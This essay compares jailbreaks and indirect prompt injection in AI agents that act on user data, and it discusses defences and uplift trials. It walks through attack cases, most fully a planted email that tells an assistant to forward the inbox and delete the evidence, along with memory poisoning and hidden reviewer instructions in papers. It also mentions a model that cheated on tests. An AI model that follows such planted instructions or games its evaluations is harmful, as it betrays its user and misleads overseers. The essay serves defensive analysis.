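# Jailbreaks and Prompt Injection in AI Agents That Act on User Data: Comparing the Risks

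## What jailbreaks and prompt injection are

Jailbreaking and prompt injection are two kinds of attack on software built around a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In a jailbreak, the user phrases a request to get the model to do something its makers trained it to refuse, such as writing a scam. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in a web page, an email or a file, and the model carries them out when it reads that material for a user. The injector is usually targeting that user, whereas a jailbreaker usually wants help against people outside the conversation.

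Neither attack could do much damage while chatbots only produced text, but both matter more now that models act. An AI agent is a language model that works through tools. The developer gives the model descriptions of functions, such as searching a mailbox, running code or paying a bill. The model writes a request to use one, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as text. This repeats until the task is finished. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) lists browsing, research, trip planning and shopping among the uses of such products. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents that work inside a company's code and command line, and others that operate a computer through its screen. It also counts more than 10,000 public servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common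 standard for connecting tools to models. Such agents can open files, fetch passwords or move money before any human checks what they are doing.

### One stream of text

A model receives instructions and all other content in one long text, which the application assembles before each step. The developer's standing instructions, called the system prompt, normally come first, followed by the user's request and the conversation so far, then whatever the tools have fetched. Software splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model calculates which token is likely to come next, adds it to the end and repeats the process. It generates all its output this way, including requests to take actions such as sending an email.

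Labels in the text mark the source of each part, and developers train models to give some parts more weight than others. But the labels are tokens too, and the weighting is learned in training rather than enforced by software. David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025 that inside a model there is no "data" and no "instruction", only the next token.

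This can happen without an attacker. In *Prompt injection*, a running series on his weblog, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes a demonstration chatbot that answered questions by searching the documentation of one of his programs. When somebody asked it for the meaning of life, it replied in the character of a witty gerbil. The search had found nothing relevant, so it returned the closest match, release notes that included an example prompt for making a model play a gerbil, and the model followed the example as an instruction.

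OpenAI trains its models on what it calls an instruction hierarchy to teach them to tell trusted instructions from untrusted ones, but it still describes the problem as hard and open. What the models learn seems to depend a good deal on surface style. In experiments on "role confusion" that Willison reports, rewording the attack text to look less like the format a model expects cut average attack success from 61% to 10%.

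### Jailbreak, direct injection, indirect injection

A jailbreak is input that a model's own user gives it to get it to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. These safeguards include refusal training and the filters, monitoring and access rules around the model. MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attacks on AI systems, also applies the term to altering the model itself to remove its refusals. People can do this with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but they then have no safeguards left to get around, so it is better to treat such changes separately from jailbreaks.

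In a direct prompt injection, the user types something that overrides the developer's instructions. The victim is usually the company that put the application online. Schneier's 2024 essay *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* mentions someone who talked a car dealership's chatbot into selling a car for one dollar. No safety rule forbids a chatbot from selling cars, but the customer got it to replace the dealer's terms with his own.

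In an indirect prompt injection, a third party places instructions in something the model reads while working. The user may never see them, because the attacker can hide text in a page or an image. Blue41's *Prompt injection 101*, from a group at the Belgian university KU Leuven, classifies an injection as direct if the attacker is the end user and indirect if the attacker is a third party. Indirect injection is the kind that threatens people who give an agent access to their accounts. From here on, "prompt injection" without an adjective means indirect injection.

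Jailbreaking and prompt injection can overlap. Willison's test for prompt injection is whether an application joins trusted and untrusted text in one prompt. By that test, a person talking to a bare model, with no developer's prompt, can jailbreak it but cannot carry out prompt injection. Many chat products, though, put part of their safety policy in the system prompt, and a user who overrides that part has both jailbroken the model and carried out prompt injection. Willison concedes this overlap, and also that techniques developed for jailbreaking can break defences against injection.

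### How the terms arose

Jon Cefalu privately reported the prompt injection flaw to OpenAI in May 2022, according to the security consultancy NCC Group. It became public that September, when Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter. In each one, Goodside asked GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an instruction to do something else, and GPT-3 followed that instruction instead. It still did so when Goodside added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain tricks.

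The next day, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) proposed the name "prompt injection", after an old website vulnerability called SQL injection. Programs use SQL to query databases. A carelessly written program builds its query by pasting whatever a visitor typed, such as a username, into a command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can then make the database run it and, say, delete a table. Goodside's translator had the same defect, because it pasted a stranger's words into an instruction that somebody else had written. Within days, Twitter users were exploiting this defect in a recruitment company's bot that answered any mention of remote work, and one of them got it to threaten the president.

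In the attacks described so far, the attacker was always the person typing. Kai Greshake and co-authors described the indirect form in 2023, according to Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking*. By then people were using "prompt injection" for nearly any trick played on a chatbot. Sander Schulhoff, who runs Learn Prompting, had classified jailbreaking as a type of prompt injection, but changed his mind after a public discussion involving Willison, Goodside and Greshake. On 5 March 2024, Willison (2024) published a post titled "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing", though he doubted it would change how people used the terms.

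Willison cared about the distinction because he thought prompt injection was far more serious than jailbreaking. In March 2024, he wrote that a jailbreak usually leads to an embarrassing screenshot. At worst, it helps a user commit a crime they could not have committed without the model, but he had heard of no real instance. He considered prompt injection more serious because it attacks applications and can do whatever the application can do. This early answer to the question of which risk is larger rests on reasoning about what an attacker could reach, without a count of cases.

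### Where the comparison with SQL fails

Parameterised queries fix SQL injection. The program sends the command and the visitor's entry to the database separately, so the database never reads the entry as a command. In 2022 Willison hoped for a similar way to call a model, with the instructions in one slot and the data in another. One version of GPT-3 already had two such slots, but text in the data slot could still override the instructions. In April 2023 he added a note that the fix looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, given how models were built at the time.

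David C explains that a database executes instructions but only stores or looks up data, so a parameterised query can rely on a distinction that already exists. A language model has no such distinction. Filters, special training and labels around untrusted text all try to add one, and he thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never be completely fixed. He prefers to compare it to an older idea from computer security, the confused deputy, in which someone with low privileges gets a program with higher privileges to act for them. Ordinary confused deputies can be fixed, but he calls language models "inherently confusable".

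According to David C, SQL injection peaked around 2010, after a decade of breaches, and is now rare on websites because safe queries became the default. If he is right, nobody can ship an equivalent default for agents, so developers have to assume that some injections will succeed and limit what they can do. He calls the analogy between SQL injection and prompt injection dangerous because people who learned web security first tend to miss this.

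Schneier compares prompt injection to a weakness in the telephone network of the 1960s, which carried its control signals on the same line as callers' voices. People made free calls with a toy whistle from a cereal box that happened to produce the right pitch, 2,600 hertz. AT&T could change the tones or keep them secret, but this kind of trick stopped working only when a new system in the 1980s moved the control signals to a separate channel. Schneier doubts that the same fix can work for language models, because the text a model reads is supposed to change what it does. Someone who tells an assistant "do what my landlord's email asks" wants the email to work as an instruction. A model that could never act on anything in an email would be safe from injection but of little use for handling email. He allows that a researcher may one day find a way to separate instructions from data.

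### One category or two

Unlike Willison, the bodies that publish standard lists of AI risks mostly group jailbreaking with prompt injection. OWASP, a non-profit foundation whose rankings of software weaknesses guide many developers, calls jailbreaking "a form of prompt injection" in *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*. A report on attacks against machine learning by the US standards agency NIST classifies jailbreaks as direct injection, which Willison called a misclassification in *Adversarial Machine Learning*. MITRE, the American research organisation behind the attack catalogue, groups the two only in part. It has a separate entry for jailbreaks, but its *LLM Prompt Injection* entry counts a user who jailbreaks a model by typing a prompt to get harmful content as a direct injector.

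There is a case for grouping jailbreaks with prompt injection, since both work by feeding a model crafted text and the same methods find both. A 2025 paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, which Willison reviewed, used one set of search techniques against twelve published defences and got past all of them. Some of those defences were built against jailbreaks and others against injections. Pillar Security's vendor article *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* concedes that a single category makes for a simpler list.

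Calling jailbreaking a form of prompt injection obscures the fact that the two need different remedies. OWASP classifies them this way, but its own entry then says that application developers can reduce injection through system prompts and input handling, while preventing jailbreaks takes continual updates to the model's training. Different companies are often responsible for these two tasks. A firm that buys "prompt injection protection" may get a filter that recognises jailbreaks and little else.

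Broad definitions of prompt injection also make statistics harder to interpret. OWASP ranked prompt injection first again in August 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that the new edition defines it as any input, from a legitimate user or an attacker, that changes a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. That definition includes jailbreaks, so the ranking can't settle whether a jailbreak or a planted email is the bigger worry. A vote among practitioners made up three quarters of the ranking's weight and real incidents made up the other quarter, with 6,639 incidents detailed enough to sort, according to Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026). On the incidents alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten. OWASP's explanation is that teams fight it so hard that few clean cases reach a public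 database. That may be right, but the record would look the same if attackers seldom used prompt injection.

### The same email assistant, attacked twice

Jailbreaks and prompt injection look very different when the target is, for example, an assistant that can search and read one person's mail and write and send messages.

In a jailbreak, the user might be a fraudster who asks for a few hundred messages impersonating a bank, each tailored to its recipient. The model refuses, so he adds a pretext and tries a few variations until it writes the messages. Because the model has an email tool, it can also send them.

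The attacker here is the user, and the people harmed are the recipients, who may never have heard of the assistant. The model's refusal training failed, as did any filter that checks what the model writes. The permissions, meaning the data an agent can read and the actions it can take for its user, did not fail, because the account belongs to the fraudster and he is entitled to send mail from it. Requiring approval before each message is sent would be useless, because the attacker would be the one approving it. Prevention falls to the company that trained the model and to whoever runs the service. The service operator can watch for bulk mailing and close the account, while the recipients have their spam filters and their own suspicion to protect them.

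In the second attack, an honest user asks the assistant to deal with the overnight mail. One email, from a stranger, contains an instruction to the assistant to forward the inbox to an outside address. The application fetches the email and adds it to the same text that holds the user's request. The model then outputs a request to use the sending tool, and the application carries it out with the user's credentials. OpenAI warns of a nearly identical case in which the attacker is after bank statements. In Schneier's version, the email also includes an instruction to delete that email afterwards, so the user may not notice anything wrong.

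Here the attacker is an outsider who can reach the assistant only by sending an email. The attack harms the user and everyone who has written to that user in confidence. Refusal training did little to prevent it, because forwarding mail is part of the assistant's job and the same request from the user would be fine. Willison gives the example of a filter trained on known jailbreaks, which may well block someone trying to coax a weapon recipe out of a model but let through a polite request to forward the latest sales figures. The model also followed a stranger's instructions over its user's, and its permissions let one process read strangers' mail, see private data and send messages out, a combination Willison warns against in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*.

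The application's developer was best placed to prevent this. David C recommends a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista on X: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to what that party should have. A stranger shouldn't be able to send mail from the user's account, so an assistant that has just read a stranger's message shouldn't be able to either. This rule prevents the assistant from answering strangers' mail unattended, which is much of what people want it for. Approval pop-ups help in this case if the user reads them, because the person clicking is the intended victim. The company that trained the model can make the attack succeed less often. The user can help a little by asking for something narrower than "deal with my mail", as OpenAI advises, though Willison thinks it unfair to leave security decisions to almost any user.

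An attacker can also combine a jailbreak with a prompt injection. Suppose the stranger's email tells the assistant to write the fraudulent bank messages and send them to everyone in the user's address book. The attack works only if the model follows a stranger's instructions and writes something it would refuse to write for its own user, so the injected instructions must include a jailbreak. If it works, the recipients get a scam from an address they know, and the service closes the user's account for fraud, even though the user only asked the assistant to answer the overnight mail.

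## What each attacker gains and who is harmed

Willison ranked prompt injection above jailbreaking in 2024 based on what each attacker gains. A jailbreaker gets knowledge or labour, such as an explanation, some code or a few hundred finished emails. The added harm depends on what the same person could have done without the model, using a search engine, a hired helper or some other tool. If he could have had the emails written elsewhere in an afternoon, the jailbreak only saved him that time. An injector gets somebody else's permissions, so the harm depends on what the agent can read and do. By this reasoning, a jailbroken chatbot with no special knowledge is close to harmless, while an injected agent with access to a bank account is dangerous.

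I think most people who work on agents would accept that much. But the reasoning only sets an upper limit on each kind of harm, and we can't rank those limits without knowing how large they are.

### What an injected agent can reach

Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, recommends treating the model inside an agent as if it were as malicious as possible. Nobody can yet make a model immune to injection, so the main limit on the damage is what the agent can do. OpenAI applied this idea in its Atlas browser, which has a "logged out mode" where the agent works without the user's credentials. The model may still follow an injected instruction in this mode, but it can't act on the user's accounts. It also can't do legitimate tasks that need an account, and Rescorla sees no way around this trade-off because the capabilities that make an agent useful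 also make it dangerous.

The underlying flaw is the confused deputy problem that David C described, in which a program uses its own authority for someone who lacks it. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an employee who is not allowed to open the personnel database and asks the company's agent for everyone's salary. The agent has access to the database for administrative work, so it runs the query and hands over the answer. The database checked permissions correctly, but it checked the agent's instead of the employee's.

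That employee at least has an account with the company. In an indirect injection, the instruction comes from a stranger with no access rights, so he gains far more through the agent than the employee does. David C's rule would lower the agent's privileges as soon as it reads a stranger's text. A less drastic rule would lower them only when the agent acts on that text, but software can't reliably tell whose instruction the model is following.

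Willison's lethal trifecta is a quick test for whether an agent is open to data theft, one result of this flaw. If an agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send data out, an attacker can use it to steal the data. Removing any one of these prevents the theft, because the attacker then has nothing to steal, no way to get instructions to the agent, or no way to get the data out. Blocking every way out is harder than it sounds, since a web request can carry data as well as an email can.

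In November 2025 Willison acknowledged that the trifecta covers only data theft and leaves out "even nastier risks". For example, an agent that deletes files on a stranger's instruction causes harm without sending data to anyone. He preferred the Agents Rule of Two, which Meta had just published. It allows an agent at most two of three properties in one session: processing untrusted input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should work under human supervision.

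Willison soon found a gap in that rule too. Meta's diagram labelled an agent "safe" if it read untrusted input and could change things but had no sensitive access, and he objected that such an agent can still do harm. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that "sensitive" was meant to include any system that matters to the user's security, so an agent without such access would be working in something like a sandbox. Meta changed the label to "lower risk". On Ayzenberg's reading, the rule does protect the user, but it protects other people less, because an agent without sensitive access may still be able to post, send or publish things that hurt them.

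Some injections don't need tools. Rescorla describes 18 scientific papers, found in 2025, that contained hidden instructions for any model reviewing them to be positive. It is unclear how well this worked, but restricting the model's permissions would not have helped, because the attackers only wanted a favourable opinion for a human to act on. Any estimate of the worst an injection can do therefore has to include what people do on an agent's advice.

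The maximum harm can also grow over time, because many agents keep a memory between sessions. Siu and colleagues describe a planted document containing the claim that a user called Alice has temporary administrator rights. The agent stores this, and in a later session it gives Alice access to a database she should not see. One planted web page can also reach every agent that reads it, so the total harm depends on the number of agents as well as on what each can do. A large provider has an advantage against such attacks because it can watch all its users at once. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said in October 2025 that the company had made it a priority to spot and block attack campaigns quickly. Willison thought this should leave a new attack only a short time to work, though users attacked in that time could still be harmed.

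### What a jailbreak adds

In *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, written before late January 2026, Schulhoff argues that most companies have no reason to worry about jailbreaks. He ran HackAPrompt, a competition that collected more than 600,000 attack prompts, and does not think jailbreaks are hard. Suppose a shop puts a chatbot on its website and a customer gets bomb-making instructions out of it. Vendors will sell the shop a guardrail, usually a second model that screens the chatbot's inputs and outputs. Even if it works, the guardrail only saves the shop some embarrassment, because the customer could have gone to ChatGPT or Claude, or downloaded an open model. He writes that only the labs can stop the models they build from producing harmful information.

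Schulhoff is nearly as relaxed about chatbots that look up documents, if the documents have proper access rights, and about agents that run code in a sandbox with no outside data. He starts to worry when an assistant can both read and send a user's email, because a planted message can then cause a serious leak.

His argument about the shop is a good one, but it concerns who can prevent the harm and has little bearing on how bad the harm is. He concedes that bomb instructions may well be bad for the world. The people near the bomb were never the shop's customers, and it makes no difference to them which chatbot the builder used. A company deciding how to spend its security budget should therefore put injection first, at least once its agents handle real data. A government worried about the worst thing AI could help someone do might reasonably put misuse first.

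An experiment from the research group Epoch AI illustrates how far misuse can reach. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mozilla publishes security fixes for its Firefox browser before they reach users. The model worked backwards from those fixes to the flaws and built working attacks on six recent Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 of computing each. A victim would only have had to load a web page for the attacker to read files on the computer and steal saved passwords. Firefox has about 200 million users, nearly all of whom may never have heard of GLM-5.3.

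Weapons of mass destruction could cause more harm, and the baseline is harder to establish. Rescorla asks how much a lack of knowledge holds attackers back, and how much of that knowledge a model can supply. For nuclear weapons, knowledge does not seem to be the main obstacle. Two physicists with doctorates once designed a plausible bomb from published literature alone, and the nuclear material is much harder to get than the design. For chemical and biological weapons, many of the ingredients are easy to buy, but the laboratory work is difficult and sometimes dangerous to the person doing it. Non-state groups have made and used the nerve agent sarin. Good advice on technique might matter a lot there. If it raised the chance of a successful attack even slightly, the expected harm could exceed that of a great many stolen mailboxes. Whether it does has to be measured, because reasoning about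 permissions can't settle it.

Schulhoff also argues that defending an agent is harder than getting a model to refuse bioweapon questions. A developer can train a model never to explain how to make a bomb, but it is much harder to train one to send email in some cases and not in others when the action looks the same either way. He reports that in his team's studies, agents were much easier to attack than models that only had to refuse a harmful question.

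In February 2026 he added a note correcting one of his examples. He had claimed that CaMeL, a defence that works out from the user's request which permissions a task needs, fails when a task requires both reading and sending mail. The note says that he mischaracterised CaMeL and that the attack he described does not work against it. His general point about "never" and "sometimes" does not depend on this example. It is strongest for bioweapons, where hardly anyone has a good reason to ask, and much weaker for hacking. Rescorla doubts that providers can reliably tell security research from an attack, since both involve looking for the same flaws. A model that helps defenders has to answer some of these requests and refuse others, which puts it in much the same position as the email agent.

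### The open-weight argument

The shop's guardrail is pointless because the customer can go to a lab's own chatbot. The lab's safeguards also matter less if he can download a model that is almost as good and remove its refusals, because jailbreaking the lab's model then gains him only the difference in capability between the two.

Van hamme made an early version of this case in *Jailbreaking*, drawing on research from 2023 and 2024. He argued that attackers take the easiest path, and that modifying a downloaded model once is easier than repeatedly adapting jailbreaks as the provider improves its defences. He also thought that jailbreaks yielded little that search engines and textbooks did not, but he expected this to change as models improved. Rescorla adds that uncensored versions of popular open models already circulate widely with very little loss of ability, and that nobody can recall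 a model once it is released.

How much an attacker gives up by using an open model depends on how far open models are behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached the best open model's score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap grows between releases, and Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out in November. The labs may also have stronger private models, which would make the true gap larger, but a jailbreaker can't access those either.

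Open models are further behind in hacking than in general ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in which Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own tests on somewhat older models, puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. That narrowing may not last, since Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag in general ability of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

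A model's willingness to carry out harmful requests matters to criminals, but test scores don't measure it. The non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it was set, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The security company Irregular gave GLM-5.3 13 hacking scenarios, each with several dependent steps. The model refused none but completed only three, as reported in Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular called this the best result it had recorded for an open-weight model, but attackers still have some reason to want a more capable one.

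*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June, more or less, that advances in open-weight models make safeguards on closed models pointless. Mythos Preview is a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and gave only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. I find "moot" too strong. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish on its own, and reports that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind about five months later. In the meantime, organisations with early access to Mythos had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Fasano and colleagues wrote the paper for Anthropic, which sells closed models and benefits if people think safeguards matter. Still,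 five months in which defenders have such a tool and most attackers do not is useful, provided that people fix the vulnerabilities they find in that time.

The largest open models are also hard to run, even though anyone can download them. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports on a study by Mozilla, which campaigns for open models. Kimi K3, one of the largest, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla recommends running it on 64 or more specialised chips. The best open model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the top, a much bigger gap than four months would suggest. A well-funded group can rent the hardware. A fraudster with one computer can pay a company to run the model, but that company can monitor him and cut him off, so jailbreaking a popular chatbot may still be his best option.

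The open-weight argument supports a lower estimate of the risk from jailbreaks, but not of the risk from misuse overall. If open models caught up completely, jailbreaks would add no risk, but the scams and break-ins would continue without them. Jailbreaks can therefore be a minor risk even if misuse is a major one.

A fair comparison would count only what each attack adds to the attacker's other options, but people usually make this adjustment for jailbreaks and forget to make it for injection. A stranger who wants to read someone's mail can try to trick her into giving up her password, or attack her browser as Ament and colleagues demonstrated, and then log in as her. Injection adds to that risk only insofar as it takes less effort, is more likely to work or is harder to notice. That may still be a lot, since a planted email needs no mistake from the victim beyond asking her assistant to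 read the mail.

### Security against one attack without the other

One might hope that a model good enough to resist jailbreaks would resist injections as well. The definitions in Siu and colleagues show why this does not follow. They judge every action in its context, which includes the user's request, what has happened so far, which sources the system has authenticated and who may access what. Write *o* for the goal of the user's request and *O* for the set of goals the agent may pursue. For an action *a*, let *H*(*a*) be 1 if the action serves the user's goal and 0 if it does not. Then:

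- A jailbreak is a request from an authenticated user with *o* ∉ *O*. The goal itself is off limits.
- An indirect prompt injection occurs when text from an unauthenticated source causes the agent to take an action with *H*(*a*) = 0.

An agent that never pursues a goal outside *O* can't be jailbroken, but it can still be vulnerable to prompt injection. Suppose an employee asks such an agent to summarise some customer emails, a legitimate request that it has no reason to refuse. One of the emails contains an instruction to send all the customer data to an outside address, and the agent follows it. This is an injection because the instruction came from an unauthenticated source and sending the data doesn't help produce the summary.

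It fails in the other direction too. An agent that never acts on instructions from unauthenticated sources can still help make a bioweapon. If a logged-in researcher asks how to turn anthrax into a weapon and the agent complies, the source is authenticated and every step the agent takes serves the request, so *H*(*a*) = 1 throughout and no injection has occurred.

An injection has to meet both conditions because many instructions from strangers are harmless. A recipe's instruction to bake something at 350°F comes from an unauthenticated source, but a cooking agent should follow it.

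But the definition is then too permissive. Siu and colleagues describe a recipe page with embedded text telling a shopping agent which of the user's payment cards to charge. They call this a security violation, even though paying for the groceries serves the user's goal. Yet under their formula, an action that serves the user's goal is secure even if the instruction came from an unauthenticated source, so this one passes. Planted text that steers the agent towards one seller's product could pass in the same way. The problem doesn't affect the two imaginary agents, whose cases are clear under the definitions. But it does suggest that the attacks hardest to define are the ones that stay within the user's task, where the user is also least likely to notice them.

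The framework is also an ideal because it relies on knowing which piece of text caused an action and whether the action served the user's goal. Siu and colleagues acknowledge that real systems can only approximate both. In practice, agents that resist one attack may also tend to resist the other, since better training might improve both. But under these definitions, resistance to one doesn't imply resistance to the other, so a developer who has tested an agent only against jailbreaks doesn't know how it will handle a hostile email.

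### When the two attacks combine

A stranger's email might get an assistant to send fraudulent bank messages to its user's contacts. Under Siu and colleagues' definitions, this is a prompt injection but not a jailbreak, because the user's request was innocent. Van hamme's terms fit this case better because he treats jailbreaking as the attacker's goal and prompt injection as one way to reach it.

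Such an attack has to overcome both the model's refusals and its resistance to strangers' instructions, so its chance of success can't be higher than the chance of overcoming the harder of the two. It may not be much lower, because one piece of crafted text can sometimes defeat both. Such attacks will probably be rare, mainly because most injectors don't need them. Forwarding a mailbox or paying an invoice involves nothing a model would refuse on principle. Even the scammer could get his text from an open-weight model. Combining the two makes sense mostly when an attacker needs something only the victim has, such as an address that the recipients trust, and also needs the agent to write the harmful material.

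A hijacked agent can harm outsiders without any jailbreak. In the customer email case, an employee asked for a summary, and customers who had never used the agent and may not have known it existed lost their data. Rescorla describes a similar chain of dependence in medicine, where software records and transcribes a patient's visit. The patient's words pass from the clinic to a transcription company, a model provider and the company that keeps the health records, though the patient may have chosen only the clinic. If someone planted instructions in a file read by an agent anywhere in that chain, the patient could be harmed.

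Prompt injection, like misuse, can harm people who never used the product. When an agent handles a private person's email, the worst injection probably affects that person's accounts and the people who write to them. The worst case is far more serious for an agent that maintains a popular piece of software and can publish updates to it, because a planted instruction could affect everyone who installs the next version.

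## Trials with people: how capability uplift is measured

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, defines capability uplift as the increase in a user's ability to cause harm with a leading model, beyond what conventional tools already allow. It proposes a standard way to measure this uplift. The basic method is a randomised controlled trial, like those used to test drugs, with access to AI as the treatment.

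### The steps of a trial

Researchers start by choosing participants who resemble the attackers they are worried about. Real attackers don't volunteer for trials, so a trial measuring the risk from amateur hackers might use students or office workers with no security training. The researchers also need a harmless task that requires the same skills as an attack, such as breaking into a practice computer or growing ordinary cells.

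Researchers then randomly split the participants into two groups. One group can use AI as well as the internet. The control group has only the internet and other existing tools, and its results are the baseline. Both groups get the same task and the same amount of time, and ideally the person scoring the results doesn't know who had AI. The gap between the groups' scores is the estimate of uplift. A statistical test gives the chance of a gap at least that large if AI made no difference. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if that chance is below 5%.

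Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI differ from people who don't. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reports on a three-day hacking contest in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Elite teams with agents completed up to 4.1 times as many tasks, while less skilled teams did worse with agents than without. But agent use was not randomly assigned. The strongest teams may also have been the best at building agents, and some weak teams may have turned to AI because they were already struggling.

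Measured uplift also depends on what the control group can use, and a weaker baseline makes the uplift larger. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run uplift trials or were running one. Some had given the control group only basic internet search, while others had given it different software or human experts to consult. For jailbreaks of a leading closed model, a fair baseline would now include an open-weight model, but the control groups in the main hacking and biology trials had no language models.

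### Points, ratios, odds and time

Let *p*₁ be the share of people who succeed with AI and *p*₀ the share who succeed without it. Researchers mostly report uplift in one of these forms:

- the difference in percentage points, *p*₁ − *p*₀
- the ratio, *p*₁ / *p*₀
- the odds ratio, which compares the odds of success in the two groups, the odds being the share who succeed divided by the share who fail
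- the time saved.

Suppose 2 in 100 novices can finish a hard task with the internet alone, and 8 in 100 can with AI. On an easier task, suppose AI raises the number from 60 to 78. The ratio is larger for the hard task (4 versus 1.3), but the gain in percentage points is larger for the easier one (18 versus 6). Someone can therefore make AI look more dangerous by quoting the ratio for the hard task and the points for the easier one, or make it look safer by doing the reverse.

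Real trials show the same reversal. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) had novices attempt several laboratory tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) had novices work on difficult biology problems at a computer.

| Task | Without AI | With AI | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio |
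|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells (Hong and colleagues) | 55.3% | 68.8% | 14 points | 1.25 | 1.8 |
| Measuring RNA (Hong and colleagues) | 6.6% | 10.4% | 4 points | 1.58 | 1.6 |
| Biology problems (Zhang and colleagues) | about 5% | just over 17% | about 12 points | about 3.4 | 4.16 |

AI helped far more with growing cells than with measuring RNA when the gain is measured in points, but more with RNA when it is measured as a ratio. Neither laboratory result was statistically significant, so they serve only as an example of how the two measures can rank tasks differently.

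Zhang and colleagues write that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those without. That figure is an odds ratio, with an "odds-ratio confidence interval" of 2.63 to 6.87, roughly the range of values that fit the data. The ratio of the two accuracies is about 3.4. At 5% accuracy the odds are 5 to 95, and multiplying them by 4.16 gives odds of about 18 to 82, or 18% accuracy. The two ratios are close when success is rare and differ more as it becomes common. For example, a rise from 50% to 80% is a ratio of 1.6 but an odds ratio of 4.

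The right measure depends on what one wants to predict. If 1,000 people attempt an attack, a gain of 6 percentage points means 60 more successes. If one knows how many attacks already succeed each year, multiplying that number by the ratio gives the new total. Both calculations assume that the same number of people try, but more might try if AI made the attack look easy.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend the ratio *U*, which is performance with AI divided by performance without it. They argue that *U* is easy to understand and allows comparisons between tasks with different scoring, including subjective grades. With grades, however, the ratio depends on how the scale is numbered. If a judge marks attack plans from 1 to 5, a rise from 2 to 4 doubles the score. Numbering the same grades from 0 to 4 makes that a rise from 1 to 3, which triples it.

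When nobody in the control group succeeds, *U* is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign that AI has given people an ability they lacked, which calls for the closest scrutiny. But in a small control group, everyone may fail by chance. If 5% of people can do a task unaided, a control group of ten will have no successes about 60% of the time.

Time saved is hard to measure because people who never finish have no finishing time. Comparing only the finishers loses the benefit of random assignment. If AI helps some weaker participants finish, for example, their slow times make AI look less useful than it was. Hong and colleagues avoided this by counting every participant up to the end of the trial. By that measure, success at growing cells came about six days earlier with AI in an eight-week trial.

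### Trials of hacking

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial run at the research organisation RAND for Britain's AI Security Institute from September 2025 to January 2026. The 157 participants included novices and people with technical skills, and only half had access to AI. Participants attempted three attack chains, which are sequences of steps towards a complete break-in. The work covered network operations, getting into an operating system, and finding and exploiting software flaws. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

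Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Most of the estimates for finishing a whole chain were not statistically significant, and the groups were too small to rule out either no uplift or quite a lot of it. Splitting 157 people by skill and by access to AI leaves at most about 40 in a typical group, where 18 percentage points is a difference of about seven people.

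Novices gained the most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI helped mainly by giving people some basic skills or the motivation to keep going, rather than by helping with every step. Novices completed challenges 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences weren't significant either, and they only include people who finished.

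Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse at least one of their questions, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-ups. The refusals slowed participants down, so the uplift figures already include some of the effect of the safeguards. But the volunteers had only a few hours, and the same delay may not matter much to a criminal who has a few months.

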